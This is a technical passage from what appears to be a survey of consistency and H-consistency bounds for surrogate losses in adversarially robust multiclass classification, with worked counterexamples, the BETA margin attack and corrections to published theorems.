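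Le and colleagues also prove that a loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as robust error only if it is a multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Any surrogate that rewards larger margins must therefore rank some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, they found a network with higher robust accuracy than another but also higher worst-case cross-entropy. Such reversals don't by themselves make a loss inconsistent, because consistency concerns only classifiers whose loss is close to the minimum.

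### A minimiser that is always wrong

The mismatch can affect even classifiers that attain the minimum exactly. If the sides of the triangle shrink from 1.8 to 1.7, with γ = 1 and the same weights, a classifier can still be robust for only one class, and the best robust error is still 0.60. The centre is now about 0.98 from each corner, so all three balls share a small region and the three guaranteed probabilities must sum to at most 1. The cross-entropy is lowest when they equal the weights, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A classifier that outputs these probabilities everywhere attains the minimum of 1.081. It always predicts label 1, so it also attains the best robust error.

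Changing its output to 0.41, 0.58 and 0.01 at every input within 0.5 of the first corner doesn't change the adversarial cross-entropy. The highest loss for class 1 is still −log 0.40, at inputs further from the corner, and the other two balls don't reach the changed region. The classifier now predicts label 2 at the first corner and label 1 at the other two. It still minimises the adversarial cross-entropy exactly, but it is wrong on every example even without an attack.

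The failures described so far all relied on near-ties, but here the wrong label leads by 0.58 to 0.41. This can't happen with two classes, because a label with a guaranteed probability above 1/2 is always ahead, and if the guaranteed probability is below 1/2, the adversary can always find an input where the label is behind. With three classes, a guaranteed probability of 0.40 doesn't determine which label is ahead. The example also works for the maximum norm, since three cubes can share a region.

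### Attacking the margin instead

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the classifier different objectives. For each wrong label, their attack searches the ball for the input where that label's score exceeds the true label's score by the most, then keeps the input with the largest excess. If this excess is positive, the classifier misclassifies that input, and if it is negative, the classifier is correct on the whole ball, provided that the searches found the exact maxima. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy at the chosen input. They call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT. The attack needs one search per wrong label, or nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100.

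On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from earlier work, BETA with 30 steps gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts. An existing attack that also targets each wrong label did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine. The results therefore support attacking the margin, but they don't show that BETA is better than other ways of doing so.

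To compare training methods, Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at γ = 8/255. They evaluated both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and the last one. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the cross-entropy, and under APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

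| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 10 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA-AT's main benefit is that its accuracy hardly drops between the best checkpoint and the last. The other methods suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT and standard adversarial training with the same number of steps differ by less than a point. Puzzlingly, the last checkpoint from standard adversarial training is more accurate under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is usually the stronger attack, so differences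 of a point or two may not mean much.

The new attack doesn't make the training objective consistent. With two classes, the input with the highest cross-entropy is also the one with the smallest margin, so BETA-AT has the same objective as standard adversarial training and fails on the same distributions. On the triangle with sides of 1.8, the rock-paper-scissors classifier still approaches the objective's lowest value, log 2.

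On the triangle with sides of 1.7, the objective can even fall as the classifier gets worse. After the change near the first corner, the margin attack on class 1 does find the mistake, but the cross-entropy there is −log 0.41, less than the −log 0.40 before the change. The average therefore drops from 1.081 to 1.071, while the robust error rises from 0.60 to 1.

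## Which multiclass adversarial losses have a proven bound?

Awasthi et al. and Mao et al. prove H-consistency bounds for four multiclass adversarial losses. All four use the ρ-margin function Φ_ρ, which gave a consistent loss for two classes.

### The four losses and their conditions

Three of the losses are the adversarial surrogates of the max, sum and constrained losses, with Φ_ρ as the auxiliary function. The fourth is the adversarial comp-sum loss, in which Φ_ρ replaces the exponential:

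max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ} Φ^τ( Σ_{y′ ≠ y} Φ_ρ( h(x′, y) − h(x′, y′) ) ).

With τ = 1, it is the closest of the four to cross-entropy.

All four bounds have the same form. For every h in H and every distribution,

R_γ(h) − R_γ\*(H) ≤ c · ( R̃(h) − R̃\*(H) + M̃(H) ) − M_γ(H),

where the gaps M̃ and M_γ can leave a remainder as before. H must be symmetric in each case. The other conditions and the factor c differ:

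| Loss | Further condition on H | Factor c |
|---|---|---|
| Max | none | 1 if m ≥ ρ, otherwise ρ/m |
| Sum | locally ρ-consistent | 1 |
| Constrained | can keep all labels but the most probable one at −ρ or lower | 1 |
| Comp-sum | locally ρ-consistent | 1/Φ^τ(1) |

In the first row, m measures how large a margin H can keep under attack. Each input where some function in H predicts a single label throughout the ball has a largest margin that such a function can keep throughout the ball, and m is the smallest of these margins.

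H is locally ρ-consistent if, for every input x, it contains a function that scores any two labels at least ρ apart everywhere in the ball around x and ranks the labels in the same order throughout the ball. If the scores are continuous, the first condition implies the second, because two scores can't switch order without being equal somewhere in between.

The factor in the last row is a correction. Mao and colleagues print Φ^τ(1) where the proof gives 1/Φ^τ(1).

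All four bounds are linear in the excess loss. If the gaps are zero and the excess comp-sum loss at τ = 1 is 0.02, the excess robust error is at most 0.029. For ordinary cross-entropy without an adversary, which is smooth near a tie, the bound on excess error at the same excess loss was 0.2. Φ_ρ has a kink at zero, so a small lead δ lowers the loss in proportion to δ.

### The excess robust error at one input

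The proofs compare the conditional excess of each loss with that of the adversarial zero-one loss. If a classifier predicts the same label ŷ with a positive margin throughout the ball around an input x, it is wrong exactly when the true label is not ŷ, so its conditional robust error is 1 − p(ŷ | x).

If the classifier doesn't do this, its conditional robust error is 1. When the true label is the one predicted at x, the adversary can move the input to a point where another label scores at least as high. For any other true label, the adversary can leave the input unchanged.

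Under the conditions in the table, H contains robust predictions of every label. (For the max loss, some inputs may have none, but there every function in H has a robust error of 1 and the excess is zero.) The lowest conditional robust error is therefore 1 − p_max, where p_max is the highest label probability at x. The excess is

- p_max − p(ŷ | x) if the prediction ŷ is the same throughout the ball,
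- p_max if it isn't.

With label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a classifier that robustly predicts the first, second or third label has an excess of 0, 0.2 or 0.3, respectively. A classifier whose prediction changes within the ball has an excess of 0.5, even if it predicts the first label at x.

### Max and constrained losses

If the prediction changes within the ball, the max loss is 1 for every true label. Otherwise it is 1 for every label except the predicted label ŷ, where it depends on the smallest margin in the ball. If this margin is at least ρ, the conditional risk is 1 − p(ŷ | x), which equals the robust error, so the bound holds with a factor of 1.

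If, however, no function in H can keep a margin above ρ/2, the lowest conditional risk for the same three probabilities is 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. A classifier that changes its prediction still has a risk of 1, so its excess loss is 0.25 while its excess error is 0.5. The factor ρ/m in the bound accounts for this ratio, which is 2 here.

The constrained loss equals the robust error at its best scores, which are 2ρ for the predicted label ŷ and −ρ for the other two. In general, the predicted label's score can't be negative, so it adds 1 to the loss of every other label at x. If the prediction changes within the ball, another label has the highest score at some attacked input and adds 1 to the loss of ŷ too.

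Zhong's proof of this theorem contains a faulty step. It first replaces every attacked input with x, which gives a valid lower bound, but then counts errors that occur only at other points of the ball. A classifier with the best possible scores at x and a different prediction nearby is a counterexample to that step. The theorem is still correct, because the proof can instead use the attacked input for ŷ and the original input for all other labels, as above.

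### Ranking the labels over the whole ball

The sum and comp-sum losses also depend on how the labels below the top one are ranked. If k other labels score at least as high as the true label, each adds 1 inside the sum, so the comp-sum loss is at least Φ^τ(k). A true label ranked second therefore has a loss of at least Φ^τ(1), one ranked third at least Φ^τ(2), and so on.

Because H is locally ρ-consistent, it contains a function that attains these values. The function's scores are at least ρ apart throughout the ball, so every label scored below the true one adds 0 to the loss. The order of the scores is also the same throughout the ball, so perturbing the input within it doesn't increase the loss. Because H is symmetric, one can also assign the scores so that they rank the labels from most to least probable.

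Zhong proves a rearrangement lemma which implies that no other order does better. If a less probable label stands above a more probable one, swapping the two gives the smaller loss to the label that occurs more often, and the average can't rise. Repeating such swaps leads to the order by probability. With sorted probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, the lowest conditional comp-sum risk is therefore

Σ_k p_k · Φ^τ(k − 1).

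For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and τ = 1, this is 0.3 · log 2 + 0.2 · log 3 ≈ 0.428.

Now suppose a classifier robustly predicts the label with the k-th highest probability. The cheapest way to do so is to move this label to the top and leave the others in order, which pushes each of the k − 1 more probable labels down one place. The excess loss is then at least

Σ_{j < k} (p_j − p_k) · ( Φ^τ(j) − Φ^τ(j − 1) ).

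No term is negative, and the first one alone is (p₁ − p_k) · Φ^τ(1). This is the excess robust error times Φ^τ(1).

If the prediction changes within the ball, the adversary can make at least one other label score as high as ŷ, the top label at x. The loss on ŷ then rises from 0 to at least Φ^τ(1), which raises the conditional risk by at least p(ŷ | x) · Φ^τ(1). Adding the increase in risk from putting ŷ first gives an excess loss of at least p₁ · Φ^τ(1). The excess robust error in this case is p₁, so the bound is again the excess robust error times Φ^τ(1).

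The table gives the lowest conditional risk for each kind of prediction when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the scores can be at least ρ apart:

| Loss | Label 1 throughout | Label 2 throughout | Label 3 throughout | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Max | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Constrained | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
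| Comp-sum, τ = 1 | 0.428 | 0.566 | 0.676 | 0.774 |

In the last column, labels 1 and 2 have the highest score in different parts of the ball, and label 3 always has the lowest. The sum loss is the case τ = 0, where Φ^τ(k) = k. Its excess in the last three columns is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which in each column is at least the excess robust error of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

### The constant in the comp-sum theorem

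For the comp-sum loss with τ = 1, the excesses in the table are 0.139, 0.248 and 0.347. Dividing them by log 2 gives 0.2, 0.358 and 0.5, which are at least as large as the excess robust errors, as the argument implies. Multiplying by log 2, as in the printed theorem, gives 0.096, 0.172 and 0.240, which are all too small to be upper bounds on those errors.

A single input whose label is certain is enough to refute the printed factor. Suppose a classifier robustly predicts the wrong label and ranks the true one second, with scores at least ρ apart. Its robust error is 1 and its comp-sum loss is Φ^τ(1). The lowest value of each is zero, and both gaps are zero because there is only one input. The printed inequality then becomes 1 ≤ Φ^τ(1)², which is false for every τ above zero. At τ = 1, for example, the right side is (log 2)² ≈ 0.48.

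With the corrected factor, the same example gives 1 ≤ 1, so no smaller factor could work for all distributions. The two versions compare as follows:

| τ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed factor, Φ^τ(1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Corrected factor, 1/Φ^τ(1) | 1 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.71 | 2 | 2.67 |

In defining the loss, Mao and colleagues also mistakenly reverse the score difference inside Φ_ρ, printing it as h(x′, y′) − h(x′, y). As printed, the loss would be zero if the true label scored at least ρ below every other label, and largest if it scored above them all. The proof and the paper's general definition of comp-sum losses use the correct difference. Zhong's 2025 thesis repeats both the reversed difference and the factor.

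Correcting both slips makes the guaranteed error larger by a factor of about 2.1 at τ = 1. The bound is still linear and independent of the number of classes, and it needs the same conditions on H.

The corrected factor grows with τ because the loss becomes smaller, and dividing the loss by Φ^τ(1) would make the factor 1 for every τ. The growth is therefore not a reason to prefer a small τ. The choice of τ has a more substantial effect on how much the loss depends on the order of the lower labels. With ten classes and scores at least ρ apart, the robust error is the same whether the true label ranks second or last, but the loss for last place is 9 times the loss for second place at τ = 0, 3.3 times at τ = 1 and 1.8 times at τ = 2.

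### Which hypothesis sets qualify

The set of all measurable functions meets every condition for any ρ. Awasthi and colleagues point out that linear models and networks with one hidden layer do too, if their bias terms are unrestricted. With all weights on the input set to zero, the biases can give each label a constant score. These scores can be arbitrarily far apart and don't change when the adversary moves the input, so none of the conditions limits the perturbation radius γ, which affects the gap terms instead.

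If the biases are bounded, ρ has to be small enough. Consider linear models with biases between −B and B and an input at the origin. Weights can't help there, because an attack can use them to bring scores closer together. What remains is to place the constant scores:

- For the sum and comp-sum losses, n scores at least ρ apart must fit between −B and B, so ρ can be at most 2B/(n − 1).
- For the constrained loss, the predicted label needs a score of at least (n − 1)ρ to balance the others, so ρ can be at most B/(n − 1).
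- For the max loss, only the leading label has to stand apart. The factor is 1 for ρ up to 2B and ρ/(2B) beyond that, for any number of classes.

With B = 1 and ten classes, the limits are 0.22 for the sum and comp-sum losses and 0.11 for the constrained loss. With a hundred classes, they fall to 0.020 and 0.010. Linear models without bias terms don't qualify, because all their scores are zero at the origin.

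For the networks that Awasthi and colleagues study, the constant scores have size at most ΛB, where Λ bounds the total size of the output weights for each label. Replacing B with ΛB in the limits above gives values of ρ that are always small enough.

These networks have separate hidden units for each label. An ordinary image classifier shares all layers but the last, so its scoring functions can't vary independently. But the proofs only require reassigning scores among the labels, and swapping the weights and biases of a shared network's outputs does this. A shared network can also produce constant scores if its last layer has bias terms. The theorems therefore extend to shared networks, within the same limits on ρ.

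The upper limit on ρ is more than a technicality. Suppose the data sit at the origin with four labels of probability 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. Let B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, so that no two scores there can differ by more than ρ. For the sum loss, some choices of scores are:

| Labels with a score of 0.5 (all others at −0.5) | Conditional sum loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
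| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.1 | 1 |

The lowest possible loss is 1.5. Minimising the loss here amounts to maximising a convex function of the scores, so it is enough to check scores at the ends of the range. Minimising the sum loss therefore produces an exact tie between labels 1 and 2, although predicting label 1 alone would be more robust, because separating these two labels from the others lowers the loss more than separating label 1 from the rest. The tie has zero excess loss but an excess robust error of 0.4, so there is no useful bound in this case. With the max loss, the scores in the first row give 0.6 and a tie gives 1, so minimising it doesn't produce the tie.

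### What non-convexity costs

The bounds show what a low surrogate risk implies, not how to reach one. A low risk is hard to reach with Φ_ρ because an example contributes to the gradient only while some score difference lies between 0 and ρ.

The max loss gives a nonzero gradient on an example only if the true label scores highest everywhere in the perturbation ball and its smallest lead there is less than ρ. An untrained network with ten classes ranks the true label first on about a tenth of the examples, so at least about nine tenths of them give no gradient.

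The sum and comp-sum losses have a gradient more often, but it comes only from wrong labels that already score below the true label. A wrong label that scores above it adds a constant 1, which has no gradient. If the true label ranks fifth, training can raise its score to increase its lead over the lower labels, and it may overtake a higher one as a side effect. If it ranks last, there is no gradient. The constrained loss similarly pushes down wrong labels with scores between −ρ and 0, but not those with positive scores.

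Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single parameter t, and the score of label 1 minus the score of label 2 is x − t. Let γ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, with 30% of the data at 0 with label 2, 30% at 4 with label 1 and 40% at 10 with label 2. The average ρ-margin loss has four flat stretches, joined by straight slopes:

| Threshold t | Average loss | Robust error |
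|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3.5 to 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| above 11.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If gradient descent starts at t = 2 or t = 7, it stays there, with a robust error of 0.4 or 0.7 respectively. With small steps, it finds the best solution only if it starts above t = 10.5.

In this example, adversarial cross-entropy is convex in t, so gradient descent reaches its minimum from any starting point. But that minimum, near t = 9.4, does not minimize the robust error, which is 0.7 there. The ρ-margin loss is minimized where the robust error is lowest, but training may miss that minimum.

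The same flat regions also affect the search for an attack. If the margin at x is well above ρ, the loss is zero at x and at all nearby points, so its gradient gives the search no direction. For the max loss, one can minimize the margin instead, because the loss is highest where the margin is smallest.

This substitution isn't exact for the sum and comp-sum losses. Suppose there are ten classes. If the true label leads every rival by 0.2ρ at one input, the prediction is correct, but the sum loss is 9 · 0.8 = 7.2. If the true label trails one rival at another input and leads the other eight by at least ρ, the sum loss is only 1. As with cross-entropy, an attack that maximizes the loss can therefore miss a mistake, but the bounds still hold if the maximum is exact.

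Mao and colleagues give the non-convexity of Φ_ρ as their reason for deriving a smoother loss that is never smaller than the comp-sum loss.

### Choosing ρ

Because Φ_ρ(t) = Φ₁(t/ρ), doubling ρ has the same effect on the loss as halving all the scores. If H contains every multiple of its functions, the lowest risk is the same for every ρ. The choice of ρ then affects only which examples have a gradient during training and how large it is. For a lead of 0.5, the max loss is 0.5 with a slope of −1 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.1, the loss and its slope are both zero. At ρ = 10, the loss is 0.95 and the slope is −0.1.

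If the size of the scores is limited, ρ also affects which classifier has the lowest loss. In the earlier example of linear models with weights of length one, the margins under attack were 0.7 and 0.08 for the direction (0.8, 0.6) and 0.9 and −0.1 for the direction (1, 0), with the larger margin on 90% of the data. The average ρ-margin losses are:

| ρ | Direction (0.8, 0.6), robust error 0 | Direction (1, 0), robust error 10% |
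|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.190 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.100 |

At ρ = 1, every direction without robust errors has a loss of at least 0.24, so minimising the loss leads to mistakes on a tenth of the data but larger margins on the rest. The bound still holds, because the surrogate's gap is positive here. At ρ = 0.08, a direction without robust errors attains the minimum. But gradient descent started at (1, 0) doesn't move, because 90% of the data have margins above ρ and the other 10% have negative margins.

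## When do these bounds amount to consistency?

The four bounds prove consistency only where their gap terms cancel. Over all measurable functions, these terms cancel on every distribution for the max and constrained losses, but may not for the sum and comp-sum losses. When they don't, minimising the sum or comp-sum loss can produce a classifier that isn't the most robust one, even with only three classes.

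### What remains when the excess loss is zero

As the excess surrogate risk tends to zero, the right side of each bound tends to

c · M̃(H) − M_γ(H).

This remainder can't be negative, because the excess robust error on the left never is. If the remainder is zero, the excess robust error is at most c times the excess loss, and the loss is H-consistent on that distribution. If it is positive, we can't tell from the bound whether the loss is H-consistent there.

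Over all measurable functions, M_γ is how much the attack raises the lowest possible error. In the earlier example of two normal curves with means −1 and 1, the lowest error is 15.9% without an attack and 30.9% at γ = 0.5, so M_γ is 0.15.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless write that the gaps in their adversarial bounds are zero "in most common cases", as they are without an adversary. But the result they cite for the non-adversarial case doesn't apply to adversarial losses, which depend on more than the scores at x. Zhong more cautiously describes the gap as something one can't hope to estimate or minimise. In their 2023 paper, Awasthi and colleagues say the gaps vanish when the data are robustly separable and the surrogate loss satisfies "a natural condition".

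Separability takes care of M_γ, which can't exceed the lowest robust error. For the surrogate's gap, they refer to their 2021 paper. There, Awasthi and colleagues assume that the adversarial surrogate is calibrated and that some function in H attains the lowest possible surrogate risk without an attack. This isn't enough. Suppose half the data sit at a point A with label 1 and half at a distant point B with label 2. Let ρ = 1, and let H contain only four functions, where s is again the score of label 1 minus that of label 2:

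| s in the ball around A | s in the ball around B | ρ-margin loss, no attack | ρ-margin loss under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 at A, falling to 0 at the edge | −1 at B, rising to 0 at the edge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first function makes the data robustly separable, and the last attains the lowest possible loss without an attack. The two constant functions make the adversarial loss calibrated, because at any single input one of them attains the lowest value of both the loss and the robust error. Yet minimising the adversarial loss selects a constant function, whose robust error is 0.5. The published proof wrongly applies the condition at attacked inputs, where there may be no data.

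For the max, sum and comp-sum losses, the gap is zero if some classifier in H keeps the true label's score at least ρ above every other label's under attack, because that classifier's loss is then zero. If H contains every multiple of its functions, scaling up any robust classifier enough makes this condition hold on all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the data. The gaps therefore vanish on robustly separable data for linear models with unrestricted weights, networks with an unrestricted last layer and the class of all measurable functions.

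### Max and constrained losses are consistent

For the max and constrained losses, consistency over all measurable functions doesn't require separable data. It follows from two comparisons with the adversarial zero-one loss, both of which can be checked directly.

First, both losses are always at least as large as the adversarial zero-one loss. If an attack succeeds, the true label's margin is zero or less at some input in the ball, so the max loss there, Φ_ρ of that margin, is 1. Some wrong label has the highest score at that input, and that label alone adds 1 to the constrained loss, as in the proof of the bound.

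Second, for any classifier one can choose new scores that make the two losses equal without increasing the robust error. At each input, keep the predicted label as the single winner and give all the other labels the same lower score:

| Loss | Winner's score | Every other score | Loss if the true label wins throughout the ball | Loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | ρ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constrained | (n − 1)ρ | −ρ | 0 | 1 |

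Where the original classifier's highest score is tied, any of the tied labels can be the winner, because a tie already counts as an error.

The first comparison shows that the lowest surrogate risk is at least the lowest robust error, and the second that it is at most that. So the two are equal, and subtracting them from R_γ(h) ≤ R̃(h) gives

R_γ(h) − R_γ\* ≤ R̃(h) − R̃\*

for every measurable h, every distribution, every radius and any number of classes. The same two comparisons at a single input show that the lowest conditional risks are equal too. Hence M̃ = M_γ, and the gaps in the published bounds cancel. In the example of the normal curves, both are 0.15.

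With two classes, both losses reduce to a ρ-margin loss, and the inequality is the one Frank and Niles-Weed proved with a minimax theorem. The argument here works without that theorem because it doesn't require a description of the best attack.

On the triangle with sides of 1.8 and weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the lowest adversarial max loss is 0.60, which is also the lowest robust error. The rock-paper-scissors classifier has an adversarial max loss of 1, however small its leads are, but its adversarial cross-entropy could come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

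Awasthi and colleagues considered both losses in their 2023 paper but focused on the sum loss. They give two practical reasons: the max loss isn't differentiable, and the zero-sum constraint doesn't fit the usual softmax output. The constraint seems a minor obstacle, because subtracting the average score from every score enforces it and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The sum loss has a theoretical drawback, however, because it isn't consistent on every distribution.

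### Five points where the sum loss fails

In the sum and comp-sum losses, the loss is at least Φ^τ(2) when the true label ranks third, compared with Φ^τ(1) when it ranks second. This does no harm at a single input. But under attack, several data points can share an input, and the ranking with the lowest loss there may not belong to the most robust classifier.

For example, let γ = 1 in the Euclidean norm and take five classes with one point each:

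| Class | Position | Weight | Classes whose balls overlap with this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.9, 0) | 0.20 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0) | 0.20 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | (0, 0.9) | 0.05 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | (−2.8, 0) | 0.18 | 1 |
| 5 | (2.8, 0) | 0.37 | 2 |

The first three balls all contain the origin, which is 0.9 from each of their centres. No other three balls share an input.

A classifier can't be robust for both of two classes whose balls overlap. The maximal sets of classes without an overlap are {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5} and {2, 4}, with total weights of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.38. The lowest robust error is therefore 0.40, and the next lowest is 0.43.

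To be robust for class 3, a classifier must rank label 3 first at the origin. Labels 1 and 2 then take second and third place there, so one of the two classes has a loss of at least Φ^τ(1) and the other at least Φ^τ(2). Every classifier with a robust error of 0.40 thus has an average loss of at least

0.20 · Φ^τ(1) + 0.20 · Φ^τ(2).

Now rank the labels 1, 2, 3 at the origin, put label 1 ahead of label 4 where their balls overlap, and put label 5 ahead of label 2 where theirs do. This classifier is robust for classes 1 and 5. Classes 2 and 4 never fall below second place, and only class 3, which has little weight, falls to third. The average loss is

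(0.18 + 0.20) · Φ^τ(1) + 0.05 · Φ^τ(2).

For the sum loss (τ = 0), Φ^τ(1) = 1 and Φ^τ(2) = 2, so the two expressions are 0.60 and 0.48. For the comp-sum loss with τ = 1, the two expressions are 0.517 and 0.459 after dividing by Φ^τ(1) = log 2. Under both losses, the less robust classifier has the lower loss. Any sequence of classifiers whose loss tends to its minimum eventually has a robust error of at least 0.43, so neither loss is consistent on these data.

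This already proves the failure, but one can also find the exact minimum. The lower bounds depend only on which labels are ahead at three inputs: the origin, (−1.85, 0) in the overlap of balls 1 and 4, and (1.85, 0) in the overlap of balls 2 and 5. That leaves 6 · 2 · 2 = 24 cases. The table shows the cheapest choice in the two outer overlaps for each order at the origin, with losses again divided by Φ^τ(1):

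| Order at the origin | Robust classes | Robust error | Loss, τ = 0 | Loss, τ = 1 | Loss, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 0.43 | 0.480 | 0.459 | 0.439 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 5 | 0.43 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.467 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.487 |
| 3 first | 3, 4, 5 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.517 | 0.437 |

A classifier attains each of these values if, at every input, it ranks the classes whose balls contain that input above all the others and separates the scores by at least ρ. Ties and gaps smaller than ρ can't lower the loss further, because any other class that scores at least as high as the true label adds 1 to the sum.

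The most robust classifier assigns the origin to the lightest of the three classes there. This adds no mistakes, because classes 1 and 2 already lose to classes 4 and 5 elsewhere in their balls. But it ranks a class of weight 0.20 third, which the sum loss counts twice.

Three classes are enough for the sum loss to fail. If the points of classes 3, 4 and 5 all carry label 3, every overlap contains the same number of different labels as before, and all the numbers stay the same. The most robust classifier then predicts label 3 everywhere. Three is the minimum because the sum and max losses are identical with two classes.

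### How the gaps absorb the difference

The five-point example doesn't contradict the published sum-loss bound or the corrected comp-sum bound. Each point has one certain label, so the lowest conditional risks are all zero and each gap equals the lowest overall risk. At τ = 0, M_γ is 0.40 and M̃ is 0.48. For a classifier that minimises the loss exactly, the bound becomes

0.43 − 0.40 ≤ 0.48 − 0.40.

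It allows an excess error of 0.08, and the actual excess is 0.03. At τ = 1 the remainder is 0.059, which is also more than 0.03.

A loss can be consistent even when the remainder is positive. At τ = 3, the most robust classifier has the lowest loss in the table, so the comp-sum loss is consistent on these data. The remainder is still 0.037 because the gap also includes the extra penalty for third place, even when that penalty doesn't change which classifier is best.

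The rank effect disappears if no input lies within γ of data with three different labels. A classifier can then rank the one or two relevant labels highest at every input, so a true label that isn't ranked first is always second. Each mistake then adds exactly Φ^τ(1) to the loss, the gaps cancel, and the sum and comp-sum losses are consistent. For example, they favour the most robust classifier on the triangle with sides of 1.8.

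### Why a larger τ helps

The loss for third place is Φ^τ(2)/Φ^τ(1) times the loss for second place. This ratio is 2 at τ = 0, 1.58 at τ = 1, 1.33 at τ = 2 and 1.19 at τ = 3, and it tends to 1 as τ grows. With the weights above, the most robust classifier has the lowest loss when the ratio is below 1.2, which holds for τ above about 2.87.

No finite τ is enough for every distribution. If class 4 has weight 0.16 and class 5 has weight 0.39, the two lowest robust errors are 0.40 and 0.41. At τ = 4, the ratio is 1.10, and the corresponding losses, divided by Φ^τ(1), are 0.420 and 0.415. The less robust classifier again has the lower loss. The same arrangement of points gives a counterexample for any ratio above 1 if the two robust errors are close enough.

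However, the possible damage shrinks. With single-winner scores, each mistake costs at most Φ^τ(n − 1), so the lowest comp-sum risk is at most Φ^τ(n − 1) · R_γ\*. Every mistake also costs at least Φ^τ(1). Writing e for the excess comp-sum risk of h, this gives

R_γ(h) ≤ ( Φ^τ(n − 1) · R_γ\* + e ) / Φ^τ(1)

for every measurable h and every distribution. With ten classes, a classifier that minimises the loss has at most 9 times the lowest robust error at τ = 0, 3.3 times at τ = 1 and 1.3 times at τ = 3. If the lowest robust error is 5%, the guarantee is 45%, 17% and 6.6% respectively.

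The drawback of a larger τ is a weaker gradient on badly misclassified examples. When two other labels score at least as high as the true label and the rest score well below it, the slope of Φ^τ is 1/3 at τ = 1 but only 1/27 at τ = 3.

### Linear models with weights of fixed length

Even the max loss can fail for restricted hypothesis sets. The 2021 theorem of Awasthi and colleagues rules out every continuous loss of the margin for linear models with unit-length weights. The paper's abstract states this for every continuous surrogate in the adversarial setting, which is too broad because the max and constrained ρ-margin losses are continuous and are consistent over all measurable functions.

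*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* originally claimed that calibration is sufficient for consistency, which this theorem refuted. A remark in the revised version withdraws the claim and names the missing assumption, P-minimizability. P-minimizability requires a single function in H to come arbitrarily close to the lowest conditional risk at every input at once, which makes the gap zero. The remark also reports that simulations on two synthetic datasets still indicate consistency for calibrated losses.

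The proof by Awasthi and colleagues spreads two classes evenly around the unit circle:

- On one arc of length σ, label 1 is certain, and on the opposite arc, label 2 is certain.
- On one of the two remaining arcs, label 1 is certain, and on the other it has a probability of only 1/4.
- The radius is γ = cos(σ/2), so a linear classifier can be robust only on an arc of length σ around its own direction and on the opposite arc.

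The best direction therefore points to the middle of the first arc, and its robust error is 1 − σ/π. As the direction turns through this point, the average of a loss φ of the margin changes at a rate proportional to φ(−γ) − φ(γ). The best direction can minimise the average loss only if this rate is zero, so a consistent loss would need φ(−γ) = φ(γ). By varying σ, the authors conclude that φ would have to be symmetric around zero. But a symmetric loss gives every direction the same risk when one half of the circle has label 1 and the other half has label 2, so it isn't consistent either.

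Varying σ also varies γ, however. For a single fixed radius, the circle shows only that φ(γ) must equal φ(−γ). The adversarial ρ-margin loss meets this condition because an attack lowers both margins by γ, to 0 and −2γ, and Φ_ρ is 1 at both. The circle therefore doesn't rule out this loss at a fixed radius, although the paper states that the theorem extends to worst-case losses.

Two data points are enough to close this gap. Let γ = 0.6, and put 90% of the data at 50° on the unit circle with label 1 and the other 10% at 130° with label 2. A linear classifier with direction 0° is robust on both points, with a margin of cos 50° − 0.6 ≈ 0.043 under attack. The directions that are robust on both points are exactly those within about 3° of 0°, and with ρ = 0.2 each has an adversarial ρ-margin loss of at least 0.62. The direction 50° has a margin of 0.4 on the larger group but misclassifies the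 smaller one, so its loss is 0.10. Minimising the loss therefore leads to mistakes on data that a linear classifier can separate robustly.

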